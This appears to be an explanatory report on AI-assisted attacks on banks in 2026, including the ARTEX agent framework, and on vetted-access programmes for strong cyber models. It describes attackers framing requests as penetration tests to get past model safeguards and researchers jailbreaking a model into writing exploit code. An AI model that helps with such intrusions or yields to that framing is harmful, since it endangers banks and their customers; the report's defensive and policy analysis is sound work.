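The first sign of AI was Chinese text reading "AI autonomous penetration test console" on some pages of an outside server thought to have attacked Shinhan, according to 박 in *제2금융권도 뚫렸다…동시다발로 덮친 'AI 해킹 공포'*. The text is good evidence that somebody had installed ARTEX on the server, but it doesn't show whether ARTEX found the way into the bank and reveals almost nothing about who was using it.

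Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, thought the attackers had very likely used AI, because people would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. But hackers have long used ordinary scripts to try the same attack on hundreds of targets, which weakens his argument. Lim warned against blaming China just because the tool was in Chinese. Anyone can download ARTEX, and the authorities also declined to conclude that the attack came from China. On 4 October the chairman of the Financial Services Commission said only that he could not rule out the use of AI.

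Three days later, the security company CrowdStrike provided much better evidence. It reported that the attacker had left folders on his own servers open to the internet. The folders contained ARTEX settings, records of his sessions with AI agents, and a Chinese-language prompt with instructions for a model on how to carry out penetration tests. ARTEX itself ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model. The Paypers (2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions.

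The headlines about hackers using Claude need qualifying, because Claude Code can evidently run other companies' models. Finding it on a server therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's model broke into a bank. The requests to Claude described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) are about finding places to sell stolen Korean data. In another session, the user asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results.

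CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate" confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based this on ARTEX and the Chinese prompts. The prompts are the better clue because people normally write to an AI model in a language they know, though they can also copy someone else's prompt. CrowdStrike did not link the attacker to any known group, and The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) noted that his identity and the full extent of the breaches remained unconfirmed.

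The use of AI in this campaign is well established, though CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and nobody has published a full account of any one break-in. The evidence does not show that attackers used AI against all 16 firms.

### ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, so it needs broad access to them. In October, somebody stole the credentials that the service uses to identify itself to Microsoft's cloud. The intruders could then use them to sign in as the backup service wherever a customer had approved it, without tricking any employee into giving up a password.

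Microsoft attributed the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". A tenant is one customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. Some accounts, including Infosecurity Magazine's on the later FBI notice, instead treat 2,250, the number most often quoted, as the number of customers whose systems the attackers could enter.

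By 16 October, the security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. A day later it had seen activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000, and the attackers had succeeded at more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft pointed out that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruders took anything. ConnectWise couldn't determine whether they had, because it can't see into its customers' tenants.

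The known loss was access to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup. The company shut the service down, and customers could not restore data while it was offline. ConnectWise planned to let them start again from 26 October. Microsoft listed financial services among the 14 industries targeted, but none of these counts shows how many banks the attackers broke into.

Microsoft also reported that the group made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. That peak came from a separate effort to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that this effort failed more than 151,000 times and never succeeded. The damage came from stolen credentials, which the group used for more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes.

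The public evidence of AI use is thinner here than in Korea. It is mainly Microsoft's assessment, which ConnectWise has accepted. Microsoft runs the cloud that the group attacked, so it was well placed to judge. But Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like a script working through a list. That part of the attack would not have needed a language model.

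Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that also used ARTEX, similarly differ on how many targets it breached. The Vanguard USA wrote that the group breached about 140 in 11 days. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) also cites CrowdStrike, but says the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine of them.

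### The FBI notice

On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. In some intrusions they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Privileged access gives an attacker an administrator's powers to create accounts, change permissions and switch off protections.

IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that security experts stressed the three-hour figure was the fastest case, not an average. The figure also isn't independent of the ConnectWise investigation. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), the FBI took it from Microsoft, which had reported several such cases in its work on Storm-0940. It is still alarming for a bank, because a three-hour attack can start after the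 evening shift leaves and finish before anyone has properly read the first alert.

Attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI said they did so because these models are capable, fairly cheap, and showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as a penetration test. This fits AISI's finding in July that a DeepSeek model was far cheaper to run than Claude. The Korean attacker, however, used Grok, which contradicts US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's statement to CNBC, reported by Freedom Bunker, that AI attacks all come from Chinese models.

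Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that ARTEX was particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, staff tools and old services. It also produced bursts of traffic that can set off alarms, which agrees with Irregular's finding that models had barely improved at avoiding detection. A bank might well detect such an attack, but it would need a person or system able to respond within minutes.

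The FBI did not name a government as responsible or give a total number of victims. It linked the whole Korean figure of about 67,000 people to ARTEX, but Korean investigators had not established that as of early October.

### Payment fraud in India

The attackers in the Indian case took money. India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, first warned financial firms on 9 October that criminals were exploiting the interfaces that programs use to order payments and pay out loans. In early November it named the attackers "Crafty Falcon" and said the campaign had escalated.

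The attackers got in through unpatched software, badly configured servers and test systems that shared passwords with live ones. They used the firms' payment systems to send money to mule accounts, which criminals control or borrow to pass on stolen funds. They sometimes tested a transfer as small as one rupee before moving a large sum, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud*. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* adds that they deleted records to hinder investigators and sometimes struck at weekends and on holidays.

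Attacks succeeded against some firms that had received the earlier warnings and made repairs. Other firms had fixed only some of the problems CERT-In had identified. According to Mint's *How AI-driven cyberattacks are targeting India's financial sector*, attackers also changed their internet addresses within hours or days, so lists of addresses to block soon become outdated.

Another warning in mid-November described fraud that closely resembles the invented payments program with the faulty correction screen. The attackers changed business records or approval relationships, then relied on the ordinary payment process to complete the fraud. Every step after the change looked legitimate, and nobody was checking the changes independently. The victims included banks and technology companies that handle government-linked payments.

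CERT-In gave no total for the losses, but India's cybercrime centre described unauthorised transfers of tens of millions of rupees. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Banks, NBFCs, Fintechs As AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' Cyberattacks Escalate* (2026) names State Bank of India among the lenders that faced cyberattacks in October, but doesn't directly attribute those attacks to Crafty Falcon.

In describing the attackers' use of AI, CERT-In named ARTEX and three other publicly available tools. It said in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) that AI agents had cut the time from entry to final impact from days to a few hours. CERT-In receives the victims' incident reports, so its account is worth taking seriously. But outsiders have no equivalent of the Korean attacker's files and can't tell which thefts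 depended on AI and which were ordinary fraud.

### Crédit Mutuel Arkéa

The case with the largest loss has the weakest evidence that the attackers used AI. On 27 October, Arkéa saw signs that intruders had got into a supplier's systems. It cut the connection and told the authorities. Its chairman, Julien Carmona, says nothing at that point suggested the intruders had taken what they needed to enter the bank's own systems.

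On Sunday 1 November, fraudulent payments began to leave the bank's own account. The attackers had created false account numbers at Fortuneo, the group's online bank, and used them to order instant transfers, which go through fewer checks than ordinary ones. The money went to accounts the fraudsters had opened at other European banks, and from there to cryptocurrency platforms. The bank discovered the scale of the fraud on Tuesday morning, then cut its outside connections and its access to the payment system.

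Carmona put the cost at around €100 million, about one per cent of the bank's own funds or one quarter's profit. The independent investigator ZachXBT had traced $133 million, or roughly €118 million. He argued that an earlier alert could have stopped the thieves laundering more than $30 million of it, according to Journal de l'économie's *Plus de 100 millions d'euros disparus* (2026). The bank blocked part of the money and says its customers lost nothing.

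Carmona told the news agency AFP that advanced AI had "very probably" helped the attackers. The interview, in Boursorama's *Arkéa : le président décrit une cyberattaque "inédite en termes de sophistication"*, includes no evidence of a tool, prompt or model to support this. He also thought that the attackers had prepared for a long time, since they had real bank accounts waiting, but a well-organised gang could do that without AI. The bank's statement of 4 November, reported in Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'une cyberattaque qui a permis des "opérations frauduleuses"*, describes a sophisticated attack from outside and doesn't mention AI. As a chairman explaining a €100 million loss, Carmona also has an obvious reason to portray the attackers as highly skilled.

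A rival explanation is no better supported. L'Internaute's *Cyberattaque au Crédit Mutuel* (2026) reports that an unnamed source told the journalist Grégory Raymond the fraud probably began with a human, in a version of the scam where someone impersonates a senior executive. The bank denies that any of its staff made an error. Paris prosecutors have opened an investigation, and this case shouldn't count as an AI attack until they or the bank publish technical findings.

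### Speed, side doors and old techniques

AI has most clearly made attackers faster, particularly when one attacker goes after many victims. A Korean gang arrested this autumn offers a rough before-and-after comparison. It had been hacking since September 2025, and its alleged leader began using generative AI extensively in August 2026. Police say this greatly expanded the operation, which stole 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The alleged leader had worked in penetration testing, so AI enhanced a skill he already had. The Arkéa theft fits this pattern less well. At least five days passed between the break-in at the supplier and the first transfers, and the thieves benefited from the speed of instant payments.

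The attackers also kept choosing systems that received less attention. The Korean side systems, the Indian test servers and the backup service at ConnectWise all had access to something valuable without the protection of a core banking system. When the Korean authorities had 555 financial firms check their systems after the breaches, 130 reported shortcomings, mostly in security updates and monitoring. According to IBTimes Australia, the Korean victims lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An agent is well suited to finding gaps like these because it can keep checking neglected portals after a person would lose focus.

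Most of the techniques investigators have described are old. Criminals guessed passwords, stole credentials and used mule accounts long before language models could write code. CrowdStrike had already reported in May, in its *2026 Financial Services Threat Landscape Report*, that intrusions by human hackers at financial institutions had risen 43 per cent in two years, with attackers exploiting trusted identities and online business software. The flaws on CERT-In's list are known or newly disclosed, and no account of the Korean or ConnectWise attacks describes a zero-day. Anthropic likewise found that the attacker in its 2025 case used about as many techniques as attackers it rated a medium risk, and it considered the attack exceptional because an agent had organised the steps.

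Anthropic also pointed out that the standard catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for an agent that plans and redirects an attack by itself. An investigator who compares an intrusion with the catalogue will therefore find only familiar techniques, even if the attacker combined them in a new way. CERT-In observed agents rewriting their methods after a failed attempt and studying patches to produce exploits, both of which human experts have long done.

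ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers stole its credentials, and Arkéa has not published how they got from the supplier into its payment system. The attackers could have used a new technique at either step.

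## Who may use the strongest models, and on what terms?

The attacker in South Korea worked mainly with models that anyone can rent. Anthropic and OpenAI release the full hacking ability of their strongest models only to people and organisations they have vetted, an arrangement called controlled access. This gives the two companies a large say in which banks can use the best tools to search their own systems, and since June 2026 the US government has had a say too.

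### How controlled access works

A developer can offer the same model in public and restricted versions. Anthropic notes beside its benchmark results that Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards for broad use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted customers, are the same underlying model. They differ in what their classifiers allow. A classifier is a separate program that inspects requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous.

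In the example of the invented payments program, the model should help a programmer tidy up the correction screen but refuse to give a thief a tool that redirects payments. Either of them, though, might ask it to find security flaws in the code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public model's classifiers block these ambiguous requests, along with a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) that works only slightly gives access only to harmless material. The classifiers also block some routine debugging, which inconveniences ordinary users. With Fable 5, blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

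Developers loosen the classifiers for vetted users, whose work consists of ambiguous requests. That may not be enough, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as combining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of them with all its safeguards on, and only 2.0 per cent once OpenAI had removed the outer safeguards for vetted users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered 95 per cent. The test is OpenAI's own and counts answers, not successful attacks. Still, a bank that passes the basic vetting shouldn't expect the model to answer most advanced requests.

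Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an administrator submits one application for the organisation, with its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also proves their identity, describes the team's security work and confirms that certain protections are in place. On most business products, approval takes effect only when the administrator assigns access to specific staff.

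Anthropic monitors how customers use its Mythos models. By default, it keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, and people can review conversations that automated checks have flagged. Banks may dislike this because prompts can contain their source code and answers can describe unfixed flaws in it. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would keep the data in storage the customer controls. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

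### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April, Anthropic first gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Apart from JPMorgan Chase, most of the 11 named partners, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and CrowdStrike, make software, chips or security products that banks use. The 40 or so other organisations in the programme build or maintain critical software.

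Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The participants were to share information with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Those terms left participants a lot of discretion over what to share, so a bank outside the programme couldn't count on learning what a bank inside it had found.

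Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model within a week of the announcement, according to unnamed people quoted in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). By 8 June, all four and JPMorgan had indicated that they had access, according to a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), who complained that the banks had not briefed the committee.

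On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) bases selection on whether a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most participants, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule favours suppliers of widely used software, and a regional bank with two million customers has little chance of being selected, however good its security team is.

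On 21 August, Anthropic widened access in a different way. It put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a scanning service for its large business customers, and began working with security vendors to build the model into their products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this by arguing that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm, while someone who receives only a finished result has much less room to do so.

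Claude Security scans code that a customer chooses and returns a list of flaws, each rated for severity and confidence, with a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The supplier of the invented payments program could use the service to learn that its correction screen accepts a new account number, but couldn't have Mythos write an attack that uses the flaw to steal money. A thief with a stolen copy of the code would also find such a list useful, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the rule that customers scan only code they own.

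#### The three tiers since October

Security teams have been able to apply for direct access to Mythos models since 6 October. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was previously for weaker models and had one level of access. It now has three levels, and the upper two are for red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
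|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking and ranking flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Required protections | Multifactor authentication, access keys replaced at least weekly | Stronger authentication, weekly keys, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on devices |
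| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks, longer at present | None |

Each of the three tiers covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a higher tier brings looser classifiers rather than a more capable model. All three forbid some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data. They also forbid denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails, so a bank that wants to rehearse one needs another tool.

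Defense Access suits most banks. It covers triage, which means checking reported flaws, discarding false ones and ranking the rest by urgency. A bank with its own red team can apply for the middle tier if it documents its security programme, names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that the team is competent, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted test report. If a bank hires outside testers, the testing firm, not the bank, must apply and then get separate approval to work for clients.

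Anthropic gives interbank transfer infrastructure as an example of what Specialized Access is for, but a bank that runs critical infrastructure must still show that it is authorised to test those systems and list what it can't do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier automatically, so the organisations Anthropic chose in April and June keep a head start.

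The rule on access keys matters because attackers using ARTEX stole such keys in the autumn, and a stolen key to a model with loosened classifiers would be far more useful to them than an ordinary key. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication and prohibits long-lived keys.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview. For a large bank, staff time and the application itself probably now cost more than the tokens.

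### OpenAI: Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier and planned for more applicants. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetting programme, in February 2026 and added a specialised model in April, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In June it made the programme part of Daybreak, a larger collection of security tools and partnerships described in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

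Daybreak has had two levels since 10 August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code, investigating incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research and authorised attacks. In August, OpenAI offered both levels to approved individuals as well as organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception.

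The rules for GPT-6 Astra are stricter. When OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it gave the full cyber capability only to a small group of testers. The testers included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether any were banks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour.

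That has happened only in part. Under OpenAI's current published terms, Blue users get a less restrictive Astra only if their organisation is also approved for Red. Other Blue users get Astra with its standard safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that solved the Zero Energy range, requires Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red, a separate approval and a verified security set-up, and accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

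Users have to switch Daybreak on before their requests get looser treatment. OpenAI lets them use it only on systems their organisation owns or has explicit permission to test. It also warns that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Since September, individual members have had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

### How the two programmes compare

Both companies check each applicant's identity and work, and both reserve attack work for organisations. They differ mainly in how much the lower level offers and how customers may use it.

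| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level, newest models | Mythos 5.2 with looser classifiers for defensive work | GPT-6.2 Astra keeps standard safeguards |
| Models for attack work | The same models, with looser classifiers | Partly separate models, such as GPT-6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Work for outside customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed under Daybreak access; separate partner programme |
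| Keeping of data | Required by default, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include an exemption |
| US government's part | Helps review applications for the top tier | Was among Astra's first testers |

A bank that only wants to check its own code gets more from Anthropic's lower tier than from OpenAI's, because Anthropic's includes the newest model with looser safeguards. At OpenAI, the bank would have to pass the stricter review for Red or use an older or smaller model. OpenAI's caution is consistent with its rating of Astra as Critical.

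Google also develops frontier models, but its documented role here is mostly as a partner. It joined Glasswing at launch, and vetted customers can use Claude through its cloud. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described only Anthropic and OpenAI as gatekeepers.

### The suspension in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Its own vetting was the only restriction on access until 12 June, when it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

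Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everybody. American banks lost Mythos 5 along with foreign ones. The order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

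#### Why the government acted

Accounts differ on why the US government issued the directive to suspend access. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same task and found that much weaker ones could do it. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* called the researchers' finding narrow and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

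Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

A third account, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, attributes the restrictions to concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would be more serious than a jailbreak of Fable, because outsiders would have reached the version with fewer safeguards. Neither Anthropic's June statement nor its later timeline mentions such a group, and the claim is much less well documented than the Amazon finding.

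#### The legal basis

Export controls normally require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The letter relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

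It isn't clear that either provision covers a customer who types a question to a model on an American server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said using cloud software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the underlying question unsettled. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

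#### How access returned

In an open letter on 14 June, security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June he waived it for Mythos 5 when the users were listed trusted partners and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Washington Examiner reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, at first only to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

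Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models, which ended the formal ban on foreign use. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad.

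Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, so a bank that meets all of Anthropic's conditions can still suddenly lose access to a model.

### Which banks are left out?

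European banks have repeatedly seemed close to getting access. On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) cited three people familiar with the plans. Four weeks later, the banks still had no access. Anthropic had reportedly agreed instead to brief the Financial Stability Board, a global body of financial authorities, on the threats the model might pose to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Banks can learn about the threats from a briefing, but they need access to the model to search their own code for flaws with it.

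Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, but the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope while the US restrictions complicated the talks. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September but not the newer Mythos 5.1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. Only organisations in the United States had access to 5.1 at that point, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya.

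Britain's access to Anthropic's Mythos models worsened during the year. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the release in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out, and that British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist. British banks still had no access to Mythos in mid-July. According to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, a government AI adviser called this a wake-up call and urged Britain to build its own AI capabilities.

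Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reported that Japan had gained access while Europe remained excluded. This is weak evidence that Japanese banks have access, since access for a country's government or for one company wouldn't necessarily extend to its banks.

The October rules name no excluded country, so a bank in Frankfurt, London or Tokyo can now apply for Defense Access on the same form as one in New York. The published rules don't show how many foreign banks Anthropic has approved, and a foreign bank that wants the top tier still needs a review involving the US government.

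Glasswing's selection rule put small American banks at a disadvantage, although they never faced a nationality rule. They too can now apply for Defense Access, or use Claude Security if they are large business customers of Anthropic. For many of them, a supplier's access probably matters more than their own. A small bank that bought the invented payments program doesn't own the code and may not be able to see it. Only the supplier could have the correction screen scanned and send every customer a fix.

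### Narrow or broad access?

The argument for limiting access to a small group was strongest in April, when almost all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. A few dozen companies could start repairing the most widely used software before criminals had a comparable model. A small group is also easier to vet and monitor than thousands of companies, and has fewer accounts that somebody could steal. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards may itself misbehave, even when its user means well.

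Banks outside Glasswing also benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, because they receive the same patch. But those patches don't cover software a bank has written for itself. No Glasswing participant will scan a German savings bank's own ledger software, and under Anthropic's rules a participant would need separate approval to do so as a service.

In April, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", while authorities prevent misuse (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't defend narrow access as permanent. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

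The strongest argument for broad access is delay. Six months passed between the Glasswing announcement and the October tiers. AISI estimates that open-weight models take about that long to catch up, so a bank that waited for the general application route may have lost most of the head start that controlled access was meant to provide.

Both companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models exclusive for a while and then sell them widely, which complicates their arguments. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them appear careful while they charge for increasingly powerful models and consider going public. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

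By the autumn, stopping a bank from using a strong model to find flaws in its own code had little remaining benefit, because Anthropic already sold Opus 5.5 to the public, and that model differed from Mythos 5.1 mainly in its safeguards. The case for restricting exploit-writing and attacks on live systems is stronger, because a thief who steals an account with that access gets working attacks rather than a list of flaws to fix. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this distinction. OpenAI's do too for its older models, but it still requires the stricter review for the newest Astra.

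## How do banks test the models and use them on their own systems?

A bank with access to a strong model can use it to learn what a criminal with the same model could do to the bank. It can also use the model to find flaws for its staff to fix. A bank that does only one of these can get a misleading picture.

To learn what a criminal could do with a model, the bank has to imitate one. Its red team might give the model a contractor's login and no source code, then watch how far it gets on a copy of the bank's network and whether the security staff notice. When the bank is looking for flaws, it gives the model every advantage, including the source code and a description of how its systems fit together. A model might find 300 mistakes in a payments program this way and still have no way to reach the program from outside. And even a perfect review of their own code would not have protected ConnectWise's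 customers in October, because the intruders signed in with stolen credentials.

Bankers have talked about the danger more than they have published measurements of it. In April, Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called Mythos a serious threat to the global banking system, while Christian Sewing of Deutsche Bank said it was causing no panic at his bank, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no institution there with access to the model at the time, so neither man was likely to be describing his own bank's tests. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which did have access, said that AI had made cyber defence harder, and that banks were rather well protected but some of what they rely on was not, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*.

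The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, a member of parliament, says that criminals could "in theory" use frontier models to help attack institutions.

### What have the banks reported?

Most of what the large banks said in April came from calls with investors or from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

| Bank | What it was doing | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Testing Mythos | Chief executive |
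| Goldman Sachs | Had Mythos and was working with Anthropic and its security vendors | Chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley | Had permission to use Mythos | Chief executive |
| Citigroup | Using Mythos for internal tests | One unnamed person |
| Bank of America | Testing Mythos internally, as a member of Glasswing from the start | One unnamed person |

These statements confirm little more than that the banks have access to the models. Executives on such calls also want to reassure investors, so they are unlikely to volunteer a list of weaknesses.

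Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (12 May 2026) has the most detail on what the tests found. A person with knowledge of the findings said that Mythos was uncovering several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities, ranked low to moderate. Reuters doesn't say whether that was the number per bank or the total for all of them.

The low rankings are less reassuring than they sound, because several of the sources said Mythos was expert at combining minor weaknesses into a serious one. For example, a thief could use a page that reveals staff usernames together with a login page that allows unlimited guesses to reach the faulty correction screen, even though a reviewer who looked at each page separately might call both weaknesses minor.

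Banks were patching some flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks, and two people thought banks might have to take systems offline more often. The findings also put pressure on banks to replace software that its makers would soon stop supporting. A senior bank regulatory official, also unnamed, said Mythos was as powerful as expected. These accounts are plausible and fit the public tests, but no bank confirmed them on the record and Anthropic declined to comment.

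Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said on the record that his team spent a weekend working out how best to use Mythos before they started looking for bugs, and had to build a methodology around it. A bank is therefore unlikely to get useful results within a day of getting access.

#### Bank of America's contractors

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank had taken on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching, on top of the 3,000 people it already had in that area. The contractors were still there in October, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*. They worked on the bank's own software and on software from its suppliers.

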